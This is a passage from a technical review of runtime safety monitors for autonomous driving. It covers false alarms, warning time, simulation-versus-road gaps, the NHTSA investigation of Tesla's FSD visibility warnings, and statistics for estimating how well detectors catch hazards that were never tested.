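The loss of availability is so much larger because an alarm ended the run. The car lost the rest of its journey after a single false alarm in an early frame, or after an alarm about a detector error that would never have led to a collision. This rule is harsh, since a real car could slow down and then carry on. But Guerin and colleagues also assumed that the car stops instantly, which makes the monitor look better at preventing collisions. The monitor prevented four of only eight collisions, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

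Stopping can itself be dangerous, and this method can measure that too. The team also tested a monitor for drones making emergency landings. The monitor removed about 81% of the hazard when scored on whether it rejected unsafe landing spots, but only about a third when scored on where the drone ended up, because it sometimes rejected a good spot when there was no other. A car that stops in the middle of an intersection has a similar problem.

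Salvi and colleagues applied the three measures to their real driving images. In one test they counted every missed object, and in another they counted only missed cars straight ahead. The monitors did much worse on the narrower test. A neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses but raised false alarms on 77% of the images. The team's own monitor, which uses human-readable rules, raised false alarms on only 3% but caught none of the hazardous misses.

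The paper presents the small loss of availability as a strength, and says safety did not improve because the worst conditions had already been excluded from the car's operational design domain. That may be true, but by these figures a monitor that never raised an alarm would have done slightly better. The published rates also correspond to only about 13 hazardous misses in 2,626 images, so a few more or fewer could change the comparison considerably.

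### Alarms about harmless anomalies

A good test of a gate should include strange things that do no harm. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, did this with a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with tape. Their gate, MarMot, gives the driving network a second, altered copy of each camera image and compares the two answers. The most sensitive version mirrors the image. If the network steers 10 degrees left for the original, it should steer 10 degrees right for the mirror image, so the score is

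u = |steering(original) + steering(mirrored)|

A score near zero means that the answers agree. The team set the threshold 10% above the highest score in seven normal laps.

They then disturbed the robot with image filters such as fog and blur, with physical changes such as an obstacle or covered lines, and by damaging its driving network. The robot left the track at strong settings but completed its lap at milder ones, so any alarm there was unnecessary. Each cell below gives the share of recordings with an alarm on the first and second circuits.

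| Disturbance | Robot left the track | Robot completed the lap |
|---|---|---|
| Image filter | 35% / 65% | 50% / 8% |
| Physical change | 44% / 56% | 22% / 44% |
| Damaged network | 100% / 100% | 53% / 23% |

With filters on the first circuit, MarMot raised an alarm more often when the robot was fine than when it was about to fail. The length of the recordings probably explains part of this. In the failed runs, the robot left the track about seven seconds after the filter came on. The harmless recordings averaged about 20 seconds, so MarMot had more time to raise an alarm in them, and each recording counted once regardless of length.

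For the damaged networks, the problem was instead where to set the threshold. The score separated harmful from harmless damage perfectly (AUROC 1.00), so a higher threshold could have removed every false alarm without losing a detection, but the seven normal laps did not show how high to set it. SelfOracle's variational autoencoder never raised an alarm about a harmless disturbance, but it caught only about 10% of the failures from filters and physical changes, and none of those from damaged networks.

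Another approach is to stop asking whether an object is unfamiliar and ask whether it is in the way. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, trained a detector to label every object as harmful or harmless according to its position. They defined a danger zone about as wide as the lane, which turns with the steering and has a depth in metres of

depth = 2 × speed in m/s + a minimum safe distance

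An object counts as harmful if enough of its base lies inside the zone. A box may therefore be harmful to a fast car but harmless to a slow one, even if the slow car is closer to it. A hose would count as harmful if it lay across the lane but not if it lay beside the road, whether or not the detector had trained on hoses.

The test drives in CARLA contained 11 kinds of object that were absent from training, including hay bales, mailboxes and shopping bags. These objects appeared 17,311 times in the labelled frames, and only 1,043 of those appearances (6%) were harmful. If a perfect novelty gate had flagged every appearance, 94% of its warnings would have been about something harmless.

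The detector's average precision for harmful objects was 0.79 on familiar objects and 0.65 on unfamiliar ones. The drop is fairly modest, especially since the team counted every detection that matched no real object against the unfamiliar score. The most common mistake was labelling an object harmful one or two frames too early, which hardly matters in a warning system. Taha and colleagues acknowledge that the rule for deciding what is harmful is crude. It treats a shopping bag in the lane as harmful, and a child running towards the lane as harmless until the child enters the zone.

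### After the alarm

An alarm about real danger helps only if there is time to act on it. In the robot tests, the robot left the track an average of about seven seconds after an external disturbance began on one circuit, and about five seconds after on the other. When Ayerdi and colleagues required the alarm to come one or two seconds before the failure, every gate did much worse on image filters. With physical changes, no gate could give six seconds' warning, because the obstacle or flashlight usually hadn't appeared by then. The damaged networks kept the robot on the track for 20 to 40 seconds before it failed, and a delay of four seconds made almost no difference to MarMot.

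The tester decides when a simulated pedestrian steps out, and therefore also decides the longest warning that any gate could give.

Stocco and Calzana allowed a supervising driver a little over four seconds to react, and Filos and colleagues allowed four, citing earlier research. Neither team measured a driver's response. Filos and colleagues did test a version of their system that asks for help when its uncertainty is high, but the help came from CARLA's autopilot, which, unlike a person, doesn't have to look up, find the hazard and work out what the alarm is about. A person who is already watching the road may need much less than four seconds, and a distracted one may need more, so a detection rate based on a fixed allowance is weak evidence of how many drivers would react in time.

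At 50 km/h, a driver who needs four seconds to react travels about 56 metres before braking. Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly another 14 metres, so the driver would need the alarm about 70 metres before the hose. At that speed, the danger zone that Taha and colleagues use reaches 28 metres plus the minimum safe distance. This is enough for a car that brakes by itself at once, but probably far too short for the driver.

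Automatic braking can also fail if the part of the system that recognizes the hazard doesn't influence the part that chooses the path. Some recent driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, so the text might seem usable as a warning signal. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* tested whether the text and the path match. The team used an image generator to add hazards to 66 real scenes, and a language model then judged whether the reasoning and the planned path each responded properly.

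| Model | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Both respond and match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for consistent reasoning | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained for reasoning like an expert's | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for accurate paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The best model's reasoning responded to the hazard in 12 scenes and its path responded in 21, but the judge found only five scenes in which both responded and the path followed from the reasoning. If the two were unrelated, both would have responded in about four scenes. Both may have responded in more than five, since the judge's count excludes paths that didn't follow from the reasoning, but the link still looks weak. The team reports that its model did 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo on this combined measure, based on five scenes compared with three.

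The test has other limits. Gemini both added the hazards to the images and judged the responses, none of the models had trained on AI-generated images, and no car drove the planned paths. Even so, these limits do not easily explain some of the mismatches between what a model wrote and what it planned. In one scene with an inserted cyclist, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without slowing down. The model trained for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. A gate that checked only the text would have counted both as successful detections.

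## Do rates from simulation hold on real roads?

No published experiment seems to have run the same gate against the same hazards both in a simulator and on a road, so nobody knows how closely the two detection rates would agree. Related experiments suggest that they could differ a lot, in either direction. Part of the difference may come from the test, because a gate can score well by reacting to the way testers added a hazard rather than to the hazard itself.

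### Hazard or editing trace?

A hose pasted into a street photograph may have sharper edges than the asphalt around it, no shadow, or the wrong pattern of camera noise. A detector that responds to these flaws would flag the pasted hose but might miss a real one.

A matched drive without the inserted hose shows whether the street itself triggers the detector. That drive contains no editing traces, so testers also need to insert a familiar object, such as a parked car, by the same method and in the same place to see whether the traces trigger it.

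Suppose a gate flags 5% of the untouched scenes, 60% of the scenes with a pasted car and 90% of those with a pasted hose. The published detection rate would be 90%. The hose would seem to add 85 percentage points if the untouched scenes were the only comparison, but only 30 when compared with the pasted cars. Even the 30-point estimate assumes that pasting in a car and pasting in a hose leave equally strong traces.

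In a drive rendered entirely in CARLA, the hose has no pasted edge because the same software renders both the hose and the street. However, the whole scene looks artificial, so a gate trained on real camera images may flag every frame. The matched drive would reveal this. Developers can avoid the problem by training the gate on simulated images, but then they are testing a different gate from the one in the car.

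In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) provide the best evidence on whether detectors respond to traces of image editing instead of unfamiliar objects. They pasted cows, sofas, boats and other objects into Cityscapes photographs and tested detectors that score each pixel. They also included real photographs of obstacles on the road, partly to catch methods that "detect image inpainting instead of anomalies".

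The pasting method changed between two editions of one test set, so comparing the editions is a rough substitute for pasting in familiar objects, which was not done. The June edition added motion blur, extra blur for distant objects and a glow to imitate overexposure, so the objects blended in better than in the March edition. The table shows the share of normal pixels that each detector wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the object pixels.

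| What the detector relies on | Pasted objects, March | Pasted objects, June | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of image features | 9% | 47% | 47% |
| Distance to the nearest training features | 14% | 33% | 30% |
| Model uncertainty | 16% | 15% | 39% |
| An extra class for unknown things | 13% | 15% | 22% |
| A network trained to separate novelty from other doubt | 94% | 78% | 47% |

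Better blending made the two feature-based detectors much worse and left the next two almost unchanged. The June edition also contained new objects, but if these had been harder to detect, the other detectors should have performed worse too.

The feature-based detectors' false-alarm rates in June were also very close to their rates on real photographs. The same was true of two other versions of the density detector, which had rates of 35% and 27% in June and 33% and 24% on real photographs. In March, when the pasting was cruder, the rates for all four were two to five times lower than on real photographs. Some of the match between June and the real photographs may be luck, since the real obstacles were smaller and stood in different kinds of street. Even with better blending, the June results did not predict that the model-uncertainty detector would do so much worse on real photographs.

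Later work has mostly avoided the problem. Shoeb and colleagues left the pasted Fishyscapes images out of their survey because many detectors are trained on pasted objects and may overfit to their artificial look. They describe overfitting as a risk but don't measure it.

Their results also give some evidence that such detectors learn more than the traces of pasting. Training one detector, RbA, on stand-in objects taken from other photographs cut its false-alarm rate on real photographs of road obstacles from 3.33% of pixels to 0.08%, at 95% detection. A detector that had learned only to recognize pasting would have gained little on real photographs.

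Pasted objects can also make a gate look worse than it is. One of the CLIP gates that Keser and colleagues tested flagged far fewer of the pasted objects than of the real road hazards. The two sets contained different objects, so the pasting may not be the reason.

### Does the best detector stay the best?

Even if the rates change, synthetic tests could still help developers choose a detector, as long as they rank detectors in much the same order as real images do. Across the 11 detectors in Fishyscapes, the rank correlation between results on one set of pasted objects and results on real photographs is 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The best detector on the pasted objects came fifth on the real photographs, and the best on the real photographs came seventh on the pasted objects.

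This change in rankings may have little to do with pasting, because rankings also change between sets of real photographs. Shoeb and colleagues list results for two such sets. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 test photographs, some taken at night or in snow. LostAndFound has 1,043, taken in conditions similar to those in Cityscapes. Sixteen detectors appear in both lists, and the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.80. That is higher than 0.65, but with so few detectors the difference could easily be due to chance.

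The rates changed far more than the rankings. RbA ranked first on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles and seventh on LostAndFound, while its false-alarm rate at 95% detection rose from 0.08% of pixels to 22.57%. For another detector, LR, the rate rose from 0.2% to 100%, so it could detect 95% of the obstacle pixels in the second set only by flagging every pixel. Both sets contain real photographs of objects on roads. A rate measured on one set of real streets may therefore be badly wrong for another, and so may a rate from a simulator that perfectly imitated the first set.

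Pixel scores are also a poor measure of how many separate objects a detector finds. In *OoDIS*, Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) relabelled 787 real test photographs to give every unfamiliar object its own outline. They then tested how well three methods found and outlined each object. The average precision, where 1 is perfect, was 0.25 for the best method, 0.14 for the second and 0.002 for the third. The order was the same on all three sources of photographs, though three methods are too few to show much about rankings in general.

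The best method, UGainS, uses RbA to find suspicious regions. RbA scored 0.95 for pixels on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles, but UGainS scored only 0.27 for separate objects on photographs from the same collection. Much of the drop comes from a strict scoring rule, which averages results over increasingly strict requirements for how closely a predicted outline must match the true one. When the outlines had to overlap by only half, the score rose to 0.47. Another likely reason is that large objects dominate a pixel score, so a detector can mark most of the obstacle pixels and still miss many small, distant objects, for which a driver would most want early warning.

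Hazards in real photographs can also be staged. In two of the three *OoDIS* sources, people placed the objects on the road for the camera. The third source consists of photographs found on the web, and UGainS scored 0.11 on it, less than half its score on either staged set. The web photographs often contain several objects, such as a group of animals, so the difference may not be due to staging. SENSE-VAD has too few real clips to make even this kind of comparison for social hazards.

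### Simulated and physical drives

Photographs can't show how a car behaves, so *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale electric car with a virtual copy of it. Three kinds of driving network steered the car around an 11-metre track. The team trained one network of each kind on simulated images and another on real ones, and checked that all six could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

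They then applied 19 image filters, such as fog, blur and noise, at five strengths each. With three networks, this made 285 settings, and the car drove one lap in each setting in both the simulated and the real world. Another 72 laps tested adversarial attacks, bringing the total to 642. The table shows how many laps the car completed without leaving the track.

| Filter | Simulator | Physical car |
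|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Blur | 21 of 75 | 13 of 75 |
| Weather | 4 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 18 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Lower image quality | 30 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
| All filters | 88 of 285 | 79 of 285 |

The totals are close, at 31% and 28%, partly because large differences cancel out. Changes in light and colour harmed the physical car's driving much more than the simulated car's, while lower image quality harmed it slightly less. The severity of failures was the same in 58% of settings, worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%. None of the adversarial attacks had a worse effect on the physical car. The team ran only one lap per setting in the simulator and one on the physical car, so some of the mismatches may be ordinary variation between laps.

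The fog in these tests was a software filter, even on the physical car. The experiment therefore shows how a real camera and real motors change the effect of an artificial disturbance, but not whether artificial fog has the same effect as real fog.

Stocco and colleagues also recorded model uncertainty, which a gate could use as its score. This uncertainty was generally higher on the physical car, even in normal driving, although the difference ranged from negligible to large depending on the network. So a threshold set in the simulator would probably cause more false alarms on the car. The comparison isn't exact, because the team estimated uncertainty from 64 runs of the network per image in the simulator and only 16 on the car.

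Uncertainty in the simulator helped predict failures on the physical track. The simulated car completed its lap safely in 86 settings, and the physical car failed in 25 of these. Simulated uncertainty was above the median in 21 of those 25 settings, and also in 21 of the 61 where the physical car was fine. If above-median uncertainty counted as an alarm, the detection rate would be 84% and the false-alarm rate 34%. But these alarms would be forecasts for whole laps, made from averages after the simulated drive ended. Such forecasts could help a team decide which physical tests to run, but the rates don't measure how well a gate would warn during a drive.

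### Which part of the simulation goes wrong?

A later experiment separated the effects of simulated physics from those of simulated images. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small car around indoor tracks with obstacles and compared this with three other kinds of test. The first was fully simulated. In the second, a physical car moved around the room while its driving software received simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, the physical car used its own sensors, and the team blended virtual objects into the data.

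The tests covered a neural network that steered from camera images and a more conventional system that located obstacles with a depth sensor. Both did well in every version of an easy course. The table shows how many runs failed in the tests where results differed.

| Test | Physical car | Full simulation | Physical car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
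| Depth-sensor system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

The simulator underestimated real performance in the first row and overestimated it in the other two. Better physics didn't help much. Simulated left turns were far too tight, and using the physical car removed that error. But the camera network still failed all five runs while it received simulated images. Simulated sensing was also the problem in the second row. When the team gave the depth-sensor system the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all its runs both in simulation and in reality.

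The third row matters most for a gate because the room was unfamiliar to the network in a way that a gate is meant to detect. The network had trained in a different room, with another floor colour and a less busy background. It failed every run in the real room but none in the simulated copy. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's static scenery hid the change. If so, a gate tested in that copy might have had little novelty to detect, and a lack of alarms there would not show whether it would raise one in the real room. Three runs of each kind are enough to raise this concern but too few to estimate a failure rate reliably.

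Mixed reality matched the physical car's failure count in all three rows. However, it pastes the virtual obstacle into a real image, so the problem of editing traces returns when testing a gate. These traces apparently didn't disrupt the driving network, but they might disrupt a detector of unfamiliar images. A team testing a gate this way would have to insert familiar virtual objects too.

### Would several simulators be better than one?

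A failure that occurs in several simulators is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which lane-keeping networks failed, then checked whether the failures recurred in other simulators. Of the failures found using one simulator, 47% recurred. The rate was 70% when the search used two simulators at once and favoured roads on which their results agreed.

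One study used three simulators, including Udacity, the source of the main results for SelfOracle, ThirdEye and the ensembles. In one example, a network stayed in its lane on a 70-metre road in Udacity but left its lane on the same road in the other two. A detection rate based on misbehaviours depends on which drives end in a misbehaviour, so SelfOracle's 77% could have been different in another simulator even if the detector had worked equally well.

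Agreement between simulators doesn't prove that they match the road, because they may share the same mistakes. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) found in *Two is Better Than One* that two simulators together predicted failures better than either one alone, but these were failures of a virtual copy of a small car, not of the car itself.

Agreement can also look high when simulators disagree about most failures. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both simple and detailed simulators. The simple ones give the driving software the exact positions of obstacles, so it doesn't have to detect them. The two kinds agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, mostly because both reported a safe drive. The simple simulators reproduced only 25.4% and 11.3% of the failures found in the detailed ones.

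The paper's text appears to swap the two systems' agreement rates, since only the pairing given here fits its other figures. The paper also states that the simple simulators missed failures more often than they produced false ones, but its precision and recall figures imply the opposite. If those figures swap the two kinds of error, the shares of failures reproduced were even lower, at 9.3% and 6.5%.

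The team then trained a classifier to predict when the simple simulator could be trusted. Even so, when they took a sample of the drives that had passed only in the simple simulator and reran it in the detailed one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% in a lane-change scenario. The team treated the detailed simulators' results as correct throughout and did not test these scenarios on a road.

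None of these studies measured a gate's detection rate. *Mind the Gap!* came closest, because it recorded a score that a gate could use. The multi-modality study, the two studies of simulator ensembles and *SimFusion* measured only how the car drove.

SelfOracle's variational autoencoder has been tested both in simulation and on a physical robot, but in separate experiments. It caught 77% of misbehaviours in the Udacity simulator, but only about 10% of the failures caused by filters and physical changes on the robot that Ayerdi and colleagues used. The vehicle, the disturbances and the rule for setting the threshold all differed, so the drop doesn't measure the reality gap, but it does show that the 77% rate is a poor predictor of the rate in another setting.

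### A warning system on public roads

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, or FSD, has a degradation detection system that resembles a gate for covariate shift. It is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view and to warn the driver. Tesla developed the system when the company began to drop radar and rely only on cameras in mid-2021.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of this system to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, to assess whether the system can detect impaired visibility and alert the driver early enough to respond. The analysis covers 3,203,754 cars, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, which cites the news site Electrek. The earlier stage covered an estimated 2.41 million.

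NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) presents the findings from that earlier stage. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency is examining whether six more crashes are related.

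Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

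The latest published step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognize an obscured view, how much longer it takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it can't recognize. For each crash, NHTSA also asks what alerts the car gave and how long before impact the last one came.

*NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, again cites Electrek and gives 12 August as the deadline for Tesla's reply. It says the investigation also covers a 2024 change that turned the alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. A gate could detect fog in time and still fail if the driver didn't notice the alert.

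### Why nine crashes don't give a detection rate

Crash files leave out the drives on which the system worked, so late or missing alerts in nine crashes don't imply a detection rate near zero. If glare blinds the cameras but the alert sounds and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report. The files also leave out drives on which the system missed the glare and nothing happened.

If N is the number of times that FSD cars met badly impaired visibility, D the detection rate and c the chance that a missed case ends in a crash, then

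crashes after a missed or late alert = N · (1 − D) · c

Suppose N is one million and all nine crashes followed a missed or late alert. If c, the share of missed cases that end in a crash, is one in 100,000, nine crashes imply 900,000 missed cases and a detection rate of 10%. If c is one in 10,000, they imply 90,000 missed cases and a detection rate of 91%. The same crash files are consistent with both rates, and neither N nor c is publicly known.

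The count of nine may also be too low. NHTSA says limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes and may have led to under-reporting. Crash files also can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, because a false alert on a clear road doesn't result in a crash.

In the July letter, the agency also asks for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let it calculate crashes per mile but not a detection rate. For that, someone would have to find periods of impaired visibility without relying on the system's own alerts, for example by having people label a random sample of recorded drives, and then count how many of those periods led to a timely alert. Tesla may be able to do this with its fleet data, but it doesn't seem to have published a detection rate.

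The investigation shows that a warning system can fail on public roads in conditions that are common and easy to simulate, but it can't show whether tests with simulated fog and glare give rates that are too high or too low.

### Robotaxis in floods and road works

Waymo's recalls in 2026 concerned flooded roads and closed construction zones that its cars met in service. These cars have no driver to take over, so an alarm would have had to make the car stop or choose another route. The flooding recall covered about 3,800 robotaxis, but that figure counts the cars that needed the remedy, not those that drove into water. Like the Tesla crashes, the recalls leave out the cases that the cars handled well.

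They also don't show which part of the system failed. A car may enter a flooded street because its software doesn't flag the water as unusual, or because it detects the water but classifies the street as passable. A closed construction zone may consist entirely of familiar cones, barriers and signs, so a novelty score could be low even when every sensor works. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the gate's score and the planned path from the moments before the car entered.

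## What does a detection rate say about hazards nobody injected?

A detection rate from injected hazards is good evidence about new versions of those hazards but weak evidence about other kinds. Suppose a gate flags 95 of 100 simulated fire hoses on different streets, day and night, in rain and sun. It will probably flag most of the next hundred simulated hoses too. But testing it on another thousand hoses would hardly help predict whether it would flag a fallen power line or a sinkhole.

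*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) makes a similar distinction. It calls an unseen example a "known unknown" if it is similar enough to known examples that its label follows from theirs, and an "unknown unknown" otherwise. Engineers can produce known unknowns by altering existing examples, as a tester does by putting the same hose in the rain. The paper says it is less clear how to deal with unknown unknowns, which are the main reason for having a gate. In ISO 21448's terms, testers measure a detection rate on known hazardous scenarios and want to apply it to unknown ones.

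### Holding out whole scenarios

Adejumo and colleagues measured the difference between new variants of a scenario and new kinds of scenario. Their main test has 235 AI-generated clips from 15 scenario families, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard, traffic lights carried as cargo and a mural on the road. The clips in each family vary in weather, light and setting, and the car responds correctly in only some of them.

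Their monitor checks the car's response, not how strange the scene looks. A vision-language model receives up to 2.5 seconds of video, stopping 2.5 seconds before the end of the clip, and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with the car's motion. It classified 83.0% of the clips correctly, compared with 74.5% when the same model classified the video in a single step. It caught 85 of the 110 wrong responses, up from 59, but raised 15 false alarms on the 125 correct ones, up from 9.

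The team also fine-tuned the model on some of the clips and tested it on the rest. When variants of the same scenario appeared in both the training and test sets, as would happen if the clips were split at random, accuracy was 93.6%. When the team held out whole groups of scenes, accuracy was 73.6% with one style of training answer and 72.8% with another. The error rate was about four times as high on unfamiliar scenarios.

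A version of the monitor without any fine-tuning scored 82.1%, so fine-tuning on some scenarios may have made it worse on the others. The team lacked the data to check whether that drop was due to chance. These figures are accuracies, not detection rates, and a monitor that always answered "normal" would have scored 53%.

The version that scored 82.1% used a cutoff that people marked by hand for each clip. Half of its 42 errors came from the mural family, where it got 10 of 31 clips right. On the other 14 families, it got 183 of 204 clips right, or 90%. The published accuracy would have been about eight percentage points higher if nobody had thought to include murals.

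In the same run, the monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real hazard, for example by driving over a hose.

Adejumo and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their test. All the footage is generated, so the results don't measure performance in real driving. The team chose part of the prompt from more than 30 wordings by comparing scores on the same 235 clips. They tested only the fine-tuned model on held-out groups, and only within the 15 families. Confirming the main result would require a locked test set of scenarios not used in development.

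### How much are 10,000 runs worth?

Variants of one hazard tend to succeed or fail together, which reduces how much they reveal about other hazards. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If a test has n runs, with m variants in each class, it carries as much information about the overall rate as the following number of independent runs:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same class. It is 0 if catching one hose doesn't change the probability that the gate will catch another, and 1 if the gate catches either every hose or none.

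Suppose testers inject 50 classes of hazard with 200 variants each, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, so the 10,000 runs provide about as much information as 100 independent runs. If the gate flags 90% of the hazards, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points instead of 0.6.

| Classes | Variants of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
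| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 952 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Running ten times as many variants of the same classes barely raises the equivalent number, because it cannot exceed the number of classes divided by ρ. Spreading the same 10,000 runs over ten times as many classes raises it nearly tenfold.

The correction applies when testers use the 50 classes to learn about hazards in general. The 10,000 runs give a precise rate for the 50 classes themselves, and 200 variants of a hose help testers find the conditions in which a gate misses hoses.

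Published tests have the same weakness. The 3,181 edited scenes in *ExceptionDrive* come from only 21 tasks, so if scenes from the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would give about as much information as 42 independent scenes. Adejumo and colleagues report a 95% interval of 77.7% to 87.2% for their main accuracy, but they acknowledge that it treats every clip as independent. If their 235 clips were split equally among families, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, they would be equivalent to about 44 independent clips, and the interval would widen to roughly 72% to 94%. The 0.3 is a guess, but the mural results make a correlation of zero implausible.

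### Fifty-nine hazards without a miss

A fairly small test could support a claim about hazards in general if testers drew the hazards at random. Suppose they draw 59 hazards independently from everything the road produces, run each one once, and the gate catches them all. If its true detection rate were only 95%, the chance of this would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Detecting all of 59 hazards therefore supports a detection rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. If the gate misses one hazard, the test needs 93 hazards to support the same rate. Supporting a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 hazards and no misses.

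The difficulty is the random draw. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define a car's failure probability in terms of how often each scenario occurs in use. For a finite list of scenarios, their definition amounts to

θ = Σ Op(x) · F(x)

where Op(x) is the share of real encounters that scenario x makes up, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise. For a gate, a failure would be a missed hazard. Testers who choose hazards from a list learn F(x) for those hazards but not Op(x).

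The AnoVox dataset has 178 types of object, three times as many as the calculation requires. But its makers chose the objects, so a perfect score wouldn't support a claim of 95% detection on real roads. Selection like this could make the measured rate too high or too low. A cow in the middle of an empty lane may be easier to detect than most real hazards, while the image changes that SiMOOD's genetic algorithm collects are probably harder.

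Zhao and colleagues liken testing on hand-picked scenarios to debugging, which looks for faults, and testing on randomly sampled driving to acceptance testing, which measures how reliable a finished system is. They note that testers can also use hand-picked scenarios to estimate reliability if they know how often each kind occurs. Fleet records might supply those frequencies for hoses and cows, but not for a hazard that nobody has listed.

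They also warn that finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. In large IBM software systems, over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Likewise, a gate that learns to catch 50 very rare hazards may be less useful than one that learns to catch a single common one.

### How many future hazards will be new?

A log of hazards from real driving makes it possible to estimate how often cars will meet a class that isn't in the log. Suppose a fleet has logged 400 hazards, and engineers have sorted them into classes. Some classes, such as debris, appear dozens of times, while 60 classes appear only once. The **Good–Turing estimate**, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next hazard belongs to an unseen class at

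60 / 400 = 15%

To see why, we can remove one entry from the log and check whether its class appears among the other 399. It doesn't for the 60 entries whose class appears only once, which make up 15% of the log. If the next hazard resembles a random entry in the log, its chance of being new should also be about 15%.

Now suppose the gate catches 95% of hazards from known classes. If u is the share of hazards from unseen classes and d is the unknown detection rate on them, then

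overall detection rate = (1 − u) × 95% + u × d

With u at 15%, the overall rate is 81% if the gate misses every unseen class and 96% if it catches them all. More tests on known classes can't narrow this range.

The 15% is uncertain. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a bound by Robbins of about 1/n on the mean squared error. For 400 hazards, the typical error is up to about five percentage points. If the true share of unseen classes were 20%, the overall detection rate could be as low as 76%.

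Classes that appear only once in the log are also poorly tested. If another 25 classes appear twice, the same reasoning gives a chance of 2 × 25 / 400, or 12.5%, that the next hazard belongs to a class seen exactly once. More than a quarter of future hazards would then come from classes with at most one example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing method to estimate how often a machine-learning system will encounter conditions for which it has too few examples, though it applies the method to sensing on small devices, not driving.

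### What the estimate assumes

The log has to be a random sample of the hazards the cars will meet. A summer log from Phoenix is a poor guide to winter in Boston. Hazards also come in bursts. If 100 of the 400 entries were streets flooded by one storm, they would raise the total but not the number of classes seen only once. Without them, the estimate would be 60 out of 300, or 20%.

How hazards get into the log also matters. If the gate selects them, the 15% applies only to hazards that the gate can detect. Labelling a random sample of drives would avoid this, but it would be slow because most drives contain no hazard. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a faster search, in which a statistical model selects about 3% of scenes for experts to examine. This works well for finding new conditions that cause perception failures,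 but the selected scenes are not a random sample.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a class. If every obstacle in the lane belongs to one class, almost nothing will be new, and 400 hazards could give an estimate close to 0%. The same hazards could give an estimate close to 100% if a red hose at night and a yellow hose at dusk are separate classes, because nearly every entry will then be the only one of its kind. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on automated driving, says that an edge case may consist of ordinary things in a combination that the system hasn't trained on. It isn't obvious when such a combination deserves its own class.

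*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical rule that counts a failure as new if the fixes already in place wouldn't deal with it. For a gate, a yellow hose would be new only if the measures that work for red hoses fail on it. The rule must be consistent, so that adding failures to the record can never turn a familiar failure into a new one.

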